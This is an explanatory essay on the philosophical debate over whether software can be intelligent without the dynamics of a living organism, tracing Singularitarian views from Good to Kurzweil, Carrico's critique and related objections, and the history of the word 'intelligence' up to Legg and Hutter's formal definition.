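# Can software be intelligent without the dynamics of a living organism? The Singularitarian view, its critics and the defence from multiple realizability

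## What do Singularitarians claim, and what would it mean to leave the organism out?

Singularitarians expect people to build machines that are more intelligent than any human being and that will transform the world. They call this transition "the Singularity", a metaphor from mathematics and the physics of black holes. Most of them also work or argue for a good outcome. In many versions of their account, the first of these machines is software that runs on computers and is intelligent without feeding, growing or healing.

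Critics of this view argue that people learned the word "intelligence" from living creatures, and that living creatures are intelligent because their bodies take in food, repair damage, and keep their temperature and chemistry within bounds. The material processes by which a living thing keeps itself in existence are called its organismic dynamics. If software has none of them, the critics argue, calling it intelligent either misuses the word or ignores what the word names. Defenders answer that intelligence is multiply realizable, meaning that the same capacity can exist in physically different systems, much as a clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal.

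### From Good to Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

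This is a performance definition of intelligence, based on what a system achieves across tasks, rather than a process definition, which is based on how the system achieves it. It does not specify what the machine is made of or whether it is alive. The explosion argument does not depend on either, because the loop runs as long as the machine can do design work.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He also thought it just possible that a computer could get by with far fewer operations per second than the brain, because neurons are unreliable and some die early, so the brain needs redundancy to compensate. Good therefore saw the fragility of living tissue as an engineering handicap. A critic could argue instead that intelligence grew out of the struggle to keep that fragile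 tissue alive.

In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers breaks the argument into three steps. First, there will be human-level AI, perhaps within centuries. Within decades of that, there will be AI above the human level, and within decades more, AI as far above the smartest humans as humans are above mice. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. The objection that intelligence requires the dynamics of a living organism applies to the first step. If software cannot be intelligent at all, that step fails, and so do the later steps that depend on it.

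Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its famous name. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed attempt at it to a column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed four ways it might come:

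- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so close that the human user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first of these doesn't involve living people. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". The criticism that Singularitarians leave out the organism therefore doesn't apply to much of what Vinge predicted.

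Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist, ranked the options differently, arguing in *The Plan to Singularity* that developing AI would be easier than enhancing human intelligence. He set 2010 as the target date. He also did the most to settle what "Singularitarian" meant. According to *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Mark Plus coined the term. An early definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian more strictly, as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and works to bring it about. Another principle described the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". Yudkowsky allowed religious motives so long as they didn't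 affect the engineering.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) broadened the term "Singularitarian" again, to include anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life. He calls our "version 1.0" bodies frail and says they require "cumbersome maintenance rituals", though a biologist might call that maintenance the basic business of being alive. Yet the Singularity he describes is a merger of people with their machines, so the organism remains, although the nonbiological part of the mind soon dwarfs it. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps that picture and the old dates: AI that passes a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, and by 2045 human minds extended millions of times over by computers connected to the brain.

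According to LessWrong's entry on the term, "Singularitarian" once referred in particular to the movement around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, but later users dropped the specific principles. Yudkowsky has since turned from trying to hasten superintelligence to warning against building it. Some people still call themselves Singularitarians. One has the word printed on a business card and, in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, uses it for a set of views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay treats as fundamentally different from narrow systems built for particular tasks. Far more people now expect machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence and remake the world than use the name, and they tend to talk of AGI or superintelligence. In the broad sense, "Singularitarian" covers anyone with that expectation.

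### Two routes to a thinking machine

Arguments about whether a machine could think often run together two quite different projects.

In one approach, engineers design or train software to perform tasks without copying any brain. An early example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended treatments for infectious diseases by applying rules its developers had written. Kurzweil's 2024 book cites a 1979 expert evaluation in which MYCIN did as well as or better than every physician in the comparison.

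Today's neural networks also leave the organism out, despite their name. A network typically starts with connections of random strength between simple units. Training on a very large number of examples then strengthens the connections that lead to right answers and weakens those that lead to wrong ones. Kurzweil calls these networks "at least roughly" modelled on mammalian brains. He needs the qualification because engineers copied only a sketch of the brain's units and connections, without the blood supply, the hormones or the constant rebuilding of cells. Kurzweil credits the recent leaps in AI to networks with many layers, and to computing power and training data cheap enough to make them work.

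The other project is to copy the brain or its principles. The most literal approach is emulation, which means running a model of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Good estimated in 1965 that a crude version, simulating all the neurons of "a whole man", might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. In reverse engineering, a looser kind of copying, researchers work out what each region of the brain does and write software that does the same. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) estimated that this would take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and expected researchers to know the principles of several hundred brain regions within about twenty years.

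In the same reply, Kurzweil said that his forecast did not depend on copying the brain. He described reverse engineering as one source of intelligent algorithms among others, and said it had hardly been one until shortly before 2006. He offered it as something like an "existence proof" that, since the brain runs on methods people can study, those methods will become available. Chalmers uses emulation similarly, as his main reason for expecting human-level AI at all, but notes that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a path quite unlike that of human intelligence.

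Only software designed or trained from scratch clearly leaves out the dynamics of a living organism. A brain model includes whatever its makers put into it. If metabolism turned out to matter for thought, they could try to model that too, though a critic will doubt that a simulated metabolism does what a real one does. Chalmers says of embodiment and culture that AI can "simply build them in". Kurzweil, answering the biologist Michael Denton, held that machines could adopt the organising principles of living things.

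The difference between trained software and emulation matters to both sides. A critic who showed that intelligence depends on living processes would have refuted the hopes for trained software but would still have to argue against emulation. The brain proves that a certain kind of living matter can be intelligent, but defenders who cite it in support of software that barely resembles a brain need a further argument.

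### Intelligence, consciousness, agency and life

Four properties often get confused in this debate. Intelligence, on a performance definition, is the ability to succeed at a wide range of tasks, but critics usually want to add a condition about how the system succeeds. Consciousness is having experiences, so that it feels like something to be the creature. Agency is acting for goals, and critics of AI usually mean goals that arise from the system itself. Life here means keeping oneself in existence through metabolism, self-repair and regulation.

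The computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 had very narrow intelligence. It pursued a goal that its makers had given it. It was not alive, and hardly anyone thinks it felt pleased to win. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is nearly the opposite. It would score nothing on any intelligence test, but it is alive and has a stake in the outcome, because it will die without food.

Singularitarian authors do not always separate intelligence from consciousness. Good did separate them. His definition of the ultraintelligent machine does not mention feeling, and he raised the possibility that a machine might feel pain as a separate ethical problem, more pressing if it contained "chemical artificial neurons". Vinge, by contrast, describes computers that are "awake" as well as superhumanly intelligent, and Kurzweil expects the merger with AI to expand consciousness along with intelligence.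 Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living or biological systems. If it is right, Vinge would have to give up the claim that the computers are awake, and Kurzweil would have to reconsider what the nonbiological part of an extended mind contributes. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion would be unaffected, because a machine that feels nothing might still design a better machine.

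### What "coherent" can mean

People who call the Singularitarian view incoherent may have any of three complaints in mind.

The simplest objection to the Singularitarian view is that it contradicts itself. "Software will be intelligent without being alive" is a contradiction only if being alive is part of what "intelligent" means, as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

A different complaint is that Singularitarians can perhaps state their forecast without contradiction, but only because they have given "intelligence" a new meaning without saying so. If so, they are predicting something other than what their listeners think they mean.

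The remaining complaint is that the view conflicts with its holders' own materialism, the belief that everything, including the mind, is physical. If thought is a physical process, it seems odd to treat the physical processes of the only known thinkers as inessential. The rhetorician Dale Carrico, a long-standing critic of the movement, has made this objection. It could be damaging because Yudkowsky insists on a natural, non-mystical event.

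A Singularitarian can reply that no one proposed to do without matter. Vinge reports that participants in a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines generally agreed that minds can exist on "nonbiological substrates", which are as physical as a brain. Kurzweil is more open to the objection, because he calls himself a "patternist", someone for whom patterns of information are the fundamental reality. He observes that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks while the pattern continues. That is true of a good deal of the body, but the pattern continues only because metabolism replaces the particles and puts the new ones in the right places. Kurzweil's example of how little the particular matter counts therefore also shows the dynamics of a living organism at work.

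A view can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who calls any person with a pulse "healthy" can say without contradiction that everybody in intensive care is healthy, but the word has lost its meaning. Someone who expects a soul to enter a computer and make it intelligent in the fullest ordinary sense keeps the word's meaning and doesn't contradict themselves, but no materialist can hold that view. The materialism test applies only to Singularitarians who believe that minds are physical, and Yudkowsky's principles left room for people with religious purposes.

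Passing all three would still not make the view true. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit was disturbing Mercury's motion. The proposal was consistent, used "planet" in the normal way and fitted the physics of the time, but the planet did not exist. Vinge's forecast could also be coherent but wrong, and he allowed for that possibility. Some participants at the 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could have left the hardware of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, engineers might end up with very powerful machines but no Singularity.

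## What exactly do the critics charge?

Dale Carrico, who taught at Berkeley and the San Francisco Art Institute, makes the fullest version of the complaint. He attacked futurists for years on a blog, Amor Mundi, and in 2009 mocked their preoccupation with "migrating" organismic intelligence (the intelligence of living bodies) into cyberspace. His motives are largely political. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), he described Singularitarians and their allies as a fringe whose ideas nonetheless suit powerful interests, because they favour rule by technical experts over democratic argument. In a summary that the P2P Foundation reprinted in *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he added that talk of "existential risk" steers decisions towards corporations and the military.

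Carrico calls his targets "Robot Cultists". A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, agreed with much of one of his tirades but thought the label ill-advised, partly because it made him sound as insular as they were. The insults can hide the fact that he has an argument. He never sets it out in steps, but put in order it runs roughly like this:

1. Every intelligence that anyone knew of before computers belonged to a living body, and human intelligence also grew up in a society with a history.
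2. The body and the history help to make intelligence what it is. They are not a container that someone could swap for another.
3. Singularitarians apply the word "intelligence" to software that has no such body and no such history.
4. So either they have changed the meaning of the word, or they believe in an intelligence that can exist apart from matter.
5. If they have changed the meaning, they are no longer forecasting what they seem to forecast. If they believe in a detachable intelligence, they contradict their own materialism.
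6. Therefore their view is incoherent.

The argument fails at step 4, which overlooks the possibility that intelligence depends entirely on matter but that more than one kind of matter could support it. *Is Intelligence Substrate Dependent* (2026) argues that even if human intelligence depends completely on its substrate (the material in which it occurs), it does not follow that no other substrate could reach the same level. Evolution has produced one way of reaching it, which does not rule out others.

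Carrico more or less accepts this. In *Miniscule Probabilities* (2008) he called consciousness a process "far from indifferent" to its substrate, but when a reader pressed him, he left open whether a radically different substrate could support it in principle. In 2009 he wrote that life and intelligence are natural phenomena and so, in principle, open to natural analysis. Someone who grants that much cannot treat "intelligent software" as a contradiction in terms. He can still argue that the forecast is unwarranted because nobody has good reason to expect such software, but that is a weaker charge than incoherence.

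Carrico is much harder on uploading, the hope of moving a particular person's mind into a computer. He refused to call it improbable, because he thinks it is impossible and rests on a confusion about what consciousness and life are. He is hard to follow largely because one post will attack both uploading and machine intelligence, although his arguments against uploading are considerably better.

### A word borrowed without its grounds

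Carrico (2007) claimed in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* that "superintelligence" has no substance apart from warranted knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have tested and accepted together. In his view, Singularitarians inflate this shared achievement into something like God's omniscience, which a single machine could possess. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he wrote that champions of AI tend to be insensitive to the intuitive, social, bodily and historical sides of human intelligence, and that they forget the brain is much more like a gland than a computer.

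He doesn't defend the remark about the gland. It has some merit, since the brain releases hormones and most of its cells signal to one another with chemicals. But it is a problem only for people who base their case for intelligent software on the brain, as advocates of emulation do. An engineer who trains software on examples can agree that the brain resembles a gland without changing approach.

Carrico also quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she wrote that if human beings were simply animals with superior brain power, the new electronic machines, so spectacularly more "intelligent" than people, really would be artificial humans. But she thought they only replaced human labour, as other machines do, by breaking a task into its simplest motions, such as doing repeated addition in place of multiplication. Their advantage was speed. In her view, they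 showed only that Thomas Hobbes had been wrong to take "reckoning with consequences" for the highest human capacity.

Arendt's view gives little support to the claim that software lacks intelligence because it lacks life. She classed reckoning as a function of the life process, and she thought machines did it better than people. But she denied that reckoning could build a "world", by which she meant the lasting things and public affairs that people share. Her complaint is that the computer belongs to no community, and giving it a metabolism would not change that.

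One of Carrico's readers objected that rejecting artificial minds because of what a word originally meant was like calling the atomic bomb logically impossible because "atom" comes from the Greek for "indivisible". Carrico answered that modern physicists borrowed the ancient word only as a suggestive label and that nobody ever treated the two concepts as the same. His answer is fair, but it also allows AI researchers to borrow "intelligence" on the same terms, so long as they don't pretend that the machine has everything the word suggests in a person. Good's definition of intelligence by performance meets that condition, though Vinge's description of computers as "awake" arguably doesn't.

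A participant in a forum thread, *Effective Altruism bogged down in semantic games*, replied to Carrico that nobody minds when engineers call part of a machine an "arm", even though it has no muscle and is simpler and less versatile than a human arm. The commenter thought an expert system, a rule-based program like MYCIN, might be intelligent in the same modest sense.

The comparison works if "intelligence", like "arm", can apply to machines as well as living things. A robot's arm lifts the crate, and lifting is most of what people want from an arm. But a sensor that beeps when the soil in a flowerpot is dry is not thirsty, because thirst is a condition of a creature that needs water. Carrico's argument requires "intelligence" to be like "thirst". People learned the word "intelligence" from living creatures, but they learned "arm" that way too, so the word's later history has to settle whether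 it can apply to machines.

Carrico came closest to supplying a reason in 2015, in *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, his response to a *New York Times* piece by Benjamin Bratton, a professor of visual arts. Bratton had argued that mature AI need not be humanlike and that people might fail to recognise it if they looked for a copy of themselves. Carrico agreed that human intelligence does not exhaust the possibilities. But he accused Bratton of rescuing a failed research programme by declaring that it had succeeded, since Bratton counted Apple's Siri and Amazon's recommendations as AI that had already arrived. He also asked why it is any better to credit machines with indifference, or with intelligence at all, if crediting them with malice is folklore.

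The last step of that question needs more argument. Malice and indifference are attitudes towards others, but intelligence, on a performance definition, is not. The computer that beat Kasparov played superb chess without any feelings about him. Carrico takes the word to mean more than performance because, he notes, people have excused slavery and cruelty by denying that the victims were intelligent. He wants the word to cover great apes and whales. Nobody wrongs an abacus or a desk lamp by refusing to call it intelligent. All his examples of beings who deserve the word are alive and can suffer, so his "intelligence" seems to include sentience, the capacity to feel. If so, he and Good disagree less about machines than they appear to.

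The view Carrico attacked is still current. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, holds that no single scale can measure intelligence. On this view, even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and such failures will not by themselves disprove outstanding general intelligence. Likewise, an excellent score on an IQ test does not justify belief in broad abilities. Carrico could fairly call excusing these failures another way of declaring victory if no evidence could ever count against a system, but evidence from a wide range of tasks still could.

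### Materialists who ignore matter

Each side accuses the other of dualism, the belief that mind and matter are two separate things. A commenter on Carrico's blog described trying to persuade a programmer friend that the brain is not a computer. The friend heard this as mysticism, as if it implied that life and intelligence have a supernatural source. In *Why So Many Transhumanists and Digital Utopians Are Incapable of Imagining There's No Heaven*, Carrico (2014) accused believers in uploading of rejecting the old division between mind and body and then rebuilding it as an "information-meat dualism". He argued that a consistent materialist remembers that actual minds occur in biological bodies and that all information has a material carrier.

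Others have made similar criticisms more mildly. Geraci and Robinson, in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, discuss "Apocalyptic AI", a set of beliefs associated with Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Its adherents divide mind from body, machine from biology and software from hardware, and look forward to a world in which people have escaped slow learning and death by moving into machines. Geraci and Robinson write that this structure comes from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts.

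The physicist Mark Gubrud worked the charge out in most detail, in a 2010 article for *The New Atlantis*. He took up a thought experiment from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), in which a robot surgeon opens a patient's skull and models a few neurons until a computer can predict exactly when they will fire. The computer then replaces them, and the surgeon moves on to the next few. At the end the skull is empty, and Moravec concludes that the mind has been "removed from the brain and transferred to a machine". Gubrud asked what was transferred. Moravec's answer is the "pattern and the process" in the head and body, the rest being "mere jelly". Gubrud considers these new names for the soul, because they refer to a true self that can leave its body behind.

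The philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who told Gubrud that he would love to be uploaded, reached the same conclusion. In an abstract for a transhumanist meeting at Harvard that year, he wrote that uploading would not preserve personal identity and that those who hope for it treat the mind as the functional equivalent of a soul.

Suppose a scanner reads a person's brain and builds two exact duplicates. If having the same pattern is enough to be the same person, each duplicate is the original. Two things that are identical to a third are identical to each other, so the duplicates must be one person. But they aren't, since one can catch a cold while the other stays well. The argument is valid, and it refutes the claim that pattern alone makes someone who they are.

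The puzzle does not show what should replace the pattern as the basis of personal identity. Gubrud proposes the continuous life of a single body. A writer for Mind Matters (2025), a site with religious sympathies, used the same puzzle against Kurzweil. Kurzweil's 2024 book doubts that a copy would be you but holds that gradual replacement of your neurons would preserve you. The writer pointed out that both procedures keep the pattern, and concluded that the soul must make the difference. An argument meant to expose a belief in souls among materialists was thus used to support that belief. Robert Hanna (2022), in *Turing, Strong AI, and the Fantasy of Transhumanist Spiritualism*, makes a stronger claim about the body than Gubrud does. He argues that selves like ours are essentially embodied and so cannot exist apart from their living bodies or outlast them "by any means whatsoever".

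All of this concerns survival. A program that engineers train from scratch isn't supposed to be anybody's continuation, so nothing has to move from a body into a machine. A commenter under the 2010 article, apparently Gubrud himself, wrote that artificial intelligence already exists and vastly outperforms people for many purposes, and predicted that within thirty years systems will be able to do anything a human can. A person can evidently think uploading is nonsense and still accept much of the Singularitarian forecast.

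Carrico thinks the dualism charge could still apply to machine intelligence, because Singularitarians seem not to care which matter does the thinking. In *Why "Why Transhumanism Won't Work" Won't Work*, Torres (2010) answered Gubrud by distinguishing dualism as a belief in two kinds of stuff from dualism as the use of two vocabularies for the same stuff. Torres drew a letter H in red dots, then replaced them with blue dots in the same positions. The H was still there, though nothing nonphysical had passed from the red dots to the blue ones. The letter supervenes on the dots, meaning that it cannot change unless they do. If minds are like that, a materialist can talk about them without mentioning neurons and still believe that everything is physical.

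Gubrud replied in the comments that an array of dots is an H only to someone who can read, and that nobody stands outside the brain reading the neurons to check that the mind is still there. This is a good objection to the letter analogy, but other patterns need no reader. A traffic jam holds up every driver in it, whoever made the cars and whether or not anyone is watching. The two writers also disagreed less than their tone suggests. Torres agreed that an upload would not be the same person, but expected it to be conscious.

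Carrico is right that information always has a material carrier. Sacred Matters' *From Sophia to Silicon* explains that moving a photograph from a phone to a website means arranging magnetic particles on another disk in a corresponding pattern. But it doesn't follow that the same information can never have a different carrier, just as a passenger who always needs a seat doesn't always need the same one. A materialist can ignore which matter carries a pattern by assuming that the difference doesn't affect the result, though that assumption may be wrong.

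A commenter who sided with Carrico under the 2014 post gave good examples for both sides of the bet. In the 1960s IBM sold a computer, the System/360 Model 30, that could run programs written for an older machine, the 1401. Many customers never rewrote their old software and used it for years on hardware quite unlike the original. The commenter admitted that software's independence from particular hardware "really works", but also mentioned a computational model of an internal combustion engine that needed one of the world's biggest supercomputers to run and still could not move a car.

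A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, expects thinking to be like running an old payroll program. Carrico expects it to be more like running a car engine. The charge of dualism doesn't settle this disagreement, because payroll programs and engines are both made of matter.

### Too little understanding to engineer from

Carrico admits that intelligence might occur in another material, but he can still object that too little is known about intelligence. In 2009 he called present knowledge of it conspicuously preliminary, and argued that it should not be treated as adequate now just because it may become adequate one day. In 2007 his blog had quoted the physicist Richard Jones, who put artificial general intelligence among the advances that need conceptual breakthroughs "whose nature or timing simply cannot be predicted".

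Carrico thinks Singularitarians use Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, to hide a gap in their argument. If the ideas behind AI are wrong, he argues, faster chips won't produce a superintelligence, just as a growing pile of sand or abacuses wouldn't. He's right that speed alone doesn't guarantee superintelligence. But Singularitarians seldom rely on speed alone, and the comparison with sand assumes that their ideas about intelligence are wrong, which he needs to show.

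Biologists direct a more specific version of the complaint at emulation. In *And everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), a blogger who had worked on zebrafish brains, which are a few hundred microns long, responded to a proposal to slice a preserved human brain, scan the slices and build a computer simulation from them. The proposal held that the upload would succeed if the simulation was accurate enough. "It won't," the blogger wrote. "It can't." Failed forecasts of simulated brains have encouraged such critics. Cogburn, in *The Simulation That Failed*, recalls that in 2009 Henry Markram, of the Blue Brain Project, said a simulation of the entire human brain would be possible within ten years, but no such simulation appeared.

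This is a sound argument against confident timetables, because nobody can schedule a result that depends on a discovery nobody has made. To show that the result won't come, though, the critic also needs to show that people cannot build what they do not understand. That premise is fairly plausible for emulation, because the builders must know which details of the brain to copy. It is much weaker for software in general. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Evolution produced brains without anyone understanding them, and training can improve a network's answers whether or not the engineers have a theory of intelligence.

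Unlike the complaints about meaning and dualism, this one depends on how engineering turns out. Carrico wrote of AI's "serial failure" when Siri was a leading example of the technology, and the systems have changed enormously since. If engineers built something intelligent, they would prove his doubts about their prospects wrong, but his point about understanding could still hold if they couldn't explain what they had built.

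### Where did the people go?

Carrico's main complaint seems to be about blame. If a bulldozer with an incapacitated driver swerves off a building site into a crowded street, he writes, it is dangerous, but imagining that it has a mind would not help anyone understand the danger better. He makes the same point about legislation. Rich people pay to shape laws, and their lobbyists sometimes write them word for word. Describing the law as an alien intelligence with a will of its own would help those people avoid blame.

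He thinks this happens with computers. After the financial crash of 2008, some commentators wrote as if inscrutable trading programs had caused it, when in his view bankers, auditors and regulators had committed or allowed an enormous but conventional fraud. When a Facebook user had a painful encounter with an automated feature, people spoke of cruelty "coming from code", though coders are people. He calls every bomb "stupid" and rejects the idea of an autonomous weapon, because somebody always builds it, pays for it and sends it out.

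This is a serious political point, but it has no bearing on whether any machine is intelligent. A true description remains true even if people would misuse it to escape blame. One party's intelligence also doesn't remove another's responsibility. A dog chooses whom to bite, but courts still hold its owner liable, and a general answers for orders that intelligent soldiers carry out. Someone who wanted to hold arms manufacturers to account could call their products intelligent and demand stricter rules for that reason.

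The bulldozer example also makes the case look easier than it is. To predict where a bulldozer will go, a bystander needs to know its speed and the angle of its tracks, and a story about its intentions would only get in the way. But someone playing against a chess program cannot hope to predict its next move by reading the code, and the practical way to guess is to ask which move would win. Describing the program as pursuing a goal therefore helps people deal with it, even though programmers gave it the goal and remain responsible for what they made. Carrico can properly insist only that nobody settle for that description and forget the programmers.

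### "AI" as a marketing term

The best-known critics of the name "AI" today are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that it is a marketing term and does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. They say sellers use it when they stand to profit from the belief that a product resembles a human being and can do work that really needs human judgement. Bender and Hanna would rather people named the particular task that a system automates, and they describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

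Carrico anticipated some of this in 2013, when he insisted that there is no such thing as "technology" in general, only particular tools that particular people make, sell, use and throw away. He also called the "smart" car obvious marketing. Like him, Bender and Hanna want readers to see the workers and companies behind the machine.

Bender and Hanna's charge is easier to support than his because it needs no theory of intelligence, but for the same reason it proves less. A term that began in marketing can still refer to something real, as does "aspirin", which began as a brand name. Salespeople may apply "AI" to many unrelated products, some of them worthless, and one or two of those products could still be intelligent in the Singularitarian's sense. The Singularitarian could even give up the word and predict machines that prove theorems, design better machines and outdo people at every other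 task on a long list. Bender and Hanna would doubt that prediction, but they would need an argument against it that doesn't depend on the term "AI".

Carrico objects to the belief that software can be intelligent without the dynamics of a living organism, while Bender and Hanna object to how companies name and market their products. If a company built a robot that fed itself, repaired its own tissues and could die, Carrico would have to reconsider, because the robot would have much of what he accuses Singularitarians of leaving out. Bender and Hanna would have no reason to change their minds if the company advertised the robot to employers as a cheap replacement for nurses. If every company stopped saying "AI" and described its products accurately, that would settle Bender and Hanna's complaint about the name, but Carrico would still object to anyone who believed that the software was intelligent.

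## Where did AI get the word "intelligence", and does it still mean the same thing?

Whether Singularitarians have changed the meaning of "intelligence" depends on what the word meant before they adopted it. The word did not originate in biology. Medieval philosophers called angels, which have no bodies, "intelligences". That usage gives materialists little support, but it does show that people saw no contradiction in speaking of an intelligence that never ate or healed.

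The link between intelligence and living bodies owes a good deal to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), Spencer described life as the continuous adjustment of an organism's internal relations to external ones, and treated intelligence as the same adjustment carried further. A mussel that closes when touched adjusts to something next to it, a deer that bolts at a scent adjusts to something half a mile away, and an astronomer who predicts an eclipse adjusts to something years away. On this account intelligence is an advanced way of being alive, so if AI researchers had taken the word from Spencer and kept his meaning, "intelligent software that is not alive" would be a contradiction.

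### From adjustment to test scores

Psychologists who wanted to measure intelligence needed something easier to count than adjustment. In 1905, Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test, initially for French children who had trouble learning. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), describes the test's thirty short tasks, which included naming parts of the body, comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits. Binet compared each child's score with those of other children of the same age, and the results predicted school performance well. In Britain, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. He called what the tasks have in common *g*, for general intelligence.

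The testers kept some of Spencer's vocabulary. Binet wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances", and W. V. Bingham, in 1937, of "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". Bingham's word "organism" gives critics of AI little support, because psychologists of that period used it for any experimental subject, rat or student, and his definition does not depend on metabolism. E. G. Boring had already moved furthest from Spencer in 1923, when he defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure.

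So people were using "intelligence" in a performance sense well before electronic computers existed. A test score is good evidence about a child because no child is born knowing the answers to that test. But Legg and Hutter point out that a computer might contain only routines for spotting patterns in shapes and continuing number series. It could get a respectable IQ score, as they note a program had done by 2003, and be nearly useless at anything else. Psychologists mostly treated performance as a sign of something in the child. Boring's definition was notorious because it treated performance as intelligence itself, which AI researchers would also be tempted to do.

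### How the field got its name

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby came closest to bringing Spencer's idea into engineering. In 1948 he demonstrated the homeostat, a set of four linked electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. When a needle strayed too far, a switch rewired that unit at random, repeatedly, until the whole set settled down. Ashby had in mind an animal keeping its temperature or blood sugar within the limits of survival, and in *Design for a Brain* (1952) he counted behaviour as adaptive if it kept such variables within those limits. His field was cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, yet by 1956 he too was writing about intelligence as the power to select the right answer from many, and suggesting that machines could amplify it.

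In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He liked the test because it separated people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, and he saw no reason to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty contests. The philosopher Ned Block, in a text on the reading list of edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, treats the test as a definition meant to fit anything intelligent, human or not. The software engineer François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), regards it as largely a device in a philosophical argument, which people later mistook for a real test. Turing expected the use of words to change, and predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

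The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. McCarthy later said he chose the name partly to get away from cybernetics and its founder, Norbert Wiener. The new field thus kept the word "intelligence" but turned away from cybernetics, which still centred on self-regulation.

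Minsky's 1968 definition, which Chollet quotes, is nearly the same: AI is the science of getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. This keeps the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" and uses people as the yardstick, but Chollet thinks it caused lasting confusion. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using some general ability, which a program may lack. Every time a computer mastered a new game, critics said that it wasn't really thinking, and AI researchers complained that the critics kept changing the criteria. Chollet largely sides with the critics. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program is that of the researchers who created it.

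Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, attacked the field's vocabulary in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He objected to "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. Labelling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND proves nothing and may mislead many people, including the programmer. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. He thought a dull technical name would also have prevented much needless excitement about the General Problem Solver, a famous early program that mainly solved puzzles.

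McDermott's exercise of replacing a suggestive name with a meaningless one also works on "intelligence". If we call a system G0034 and list what it does, I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion still applies, but nothing on the list implies that G0034 is conscious.

Biologists have also widened the word to cover organisms without a nervous system. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues put pieces of a slime mould, a single-celled organism, into a maze with food at two points. The pieces joined up, and the organism withdrew from the dead ends until one thick tube connected the food sources along the shortest route. The researchers called this a primitive intelligence. Three years later the botanist Anthony Trewavas argued for intelligence in plants, which adjust their growth to light, water and neighbours. Richard Firn replied that a plant is hardly an individual in the sense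 that intelligence requires, and 36 scientists objected in 2007 to the term "plant neurobiology", arguing that plants have no neurons.

Everyone in that dispute agrees that plants and slime moulds are alive, so being alive isn't enough to settle whether the word "intelligence" applies. Nakagaki's team used the word because the slime mould had solved a problem, which is also the usual reason for applying it to software. The dispute doesn't help answer whether something could be intelligent without being alive.

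### A formula with no organism in it

Legg and Hutter tried to define machine intelligence precisely. They condensed ten definitions from psychologists, including Binet's and Bingham's, into the statement that intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wrote "agent" where Bingham had written "organism", and then expressed the definition mathematically.

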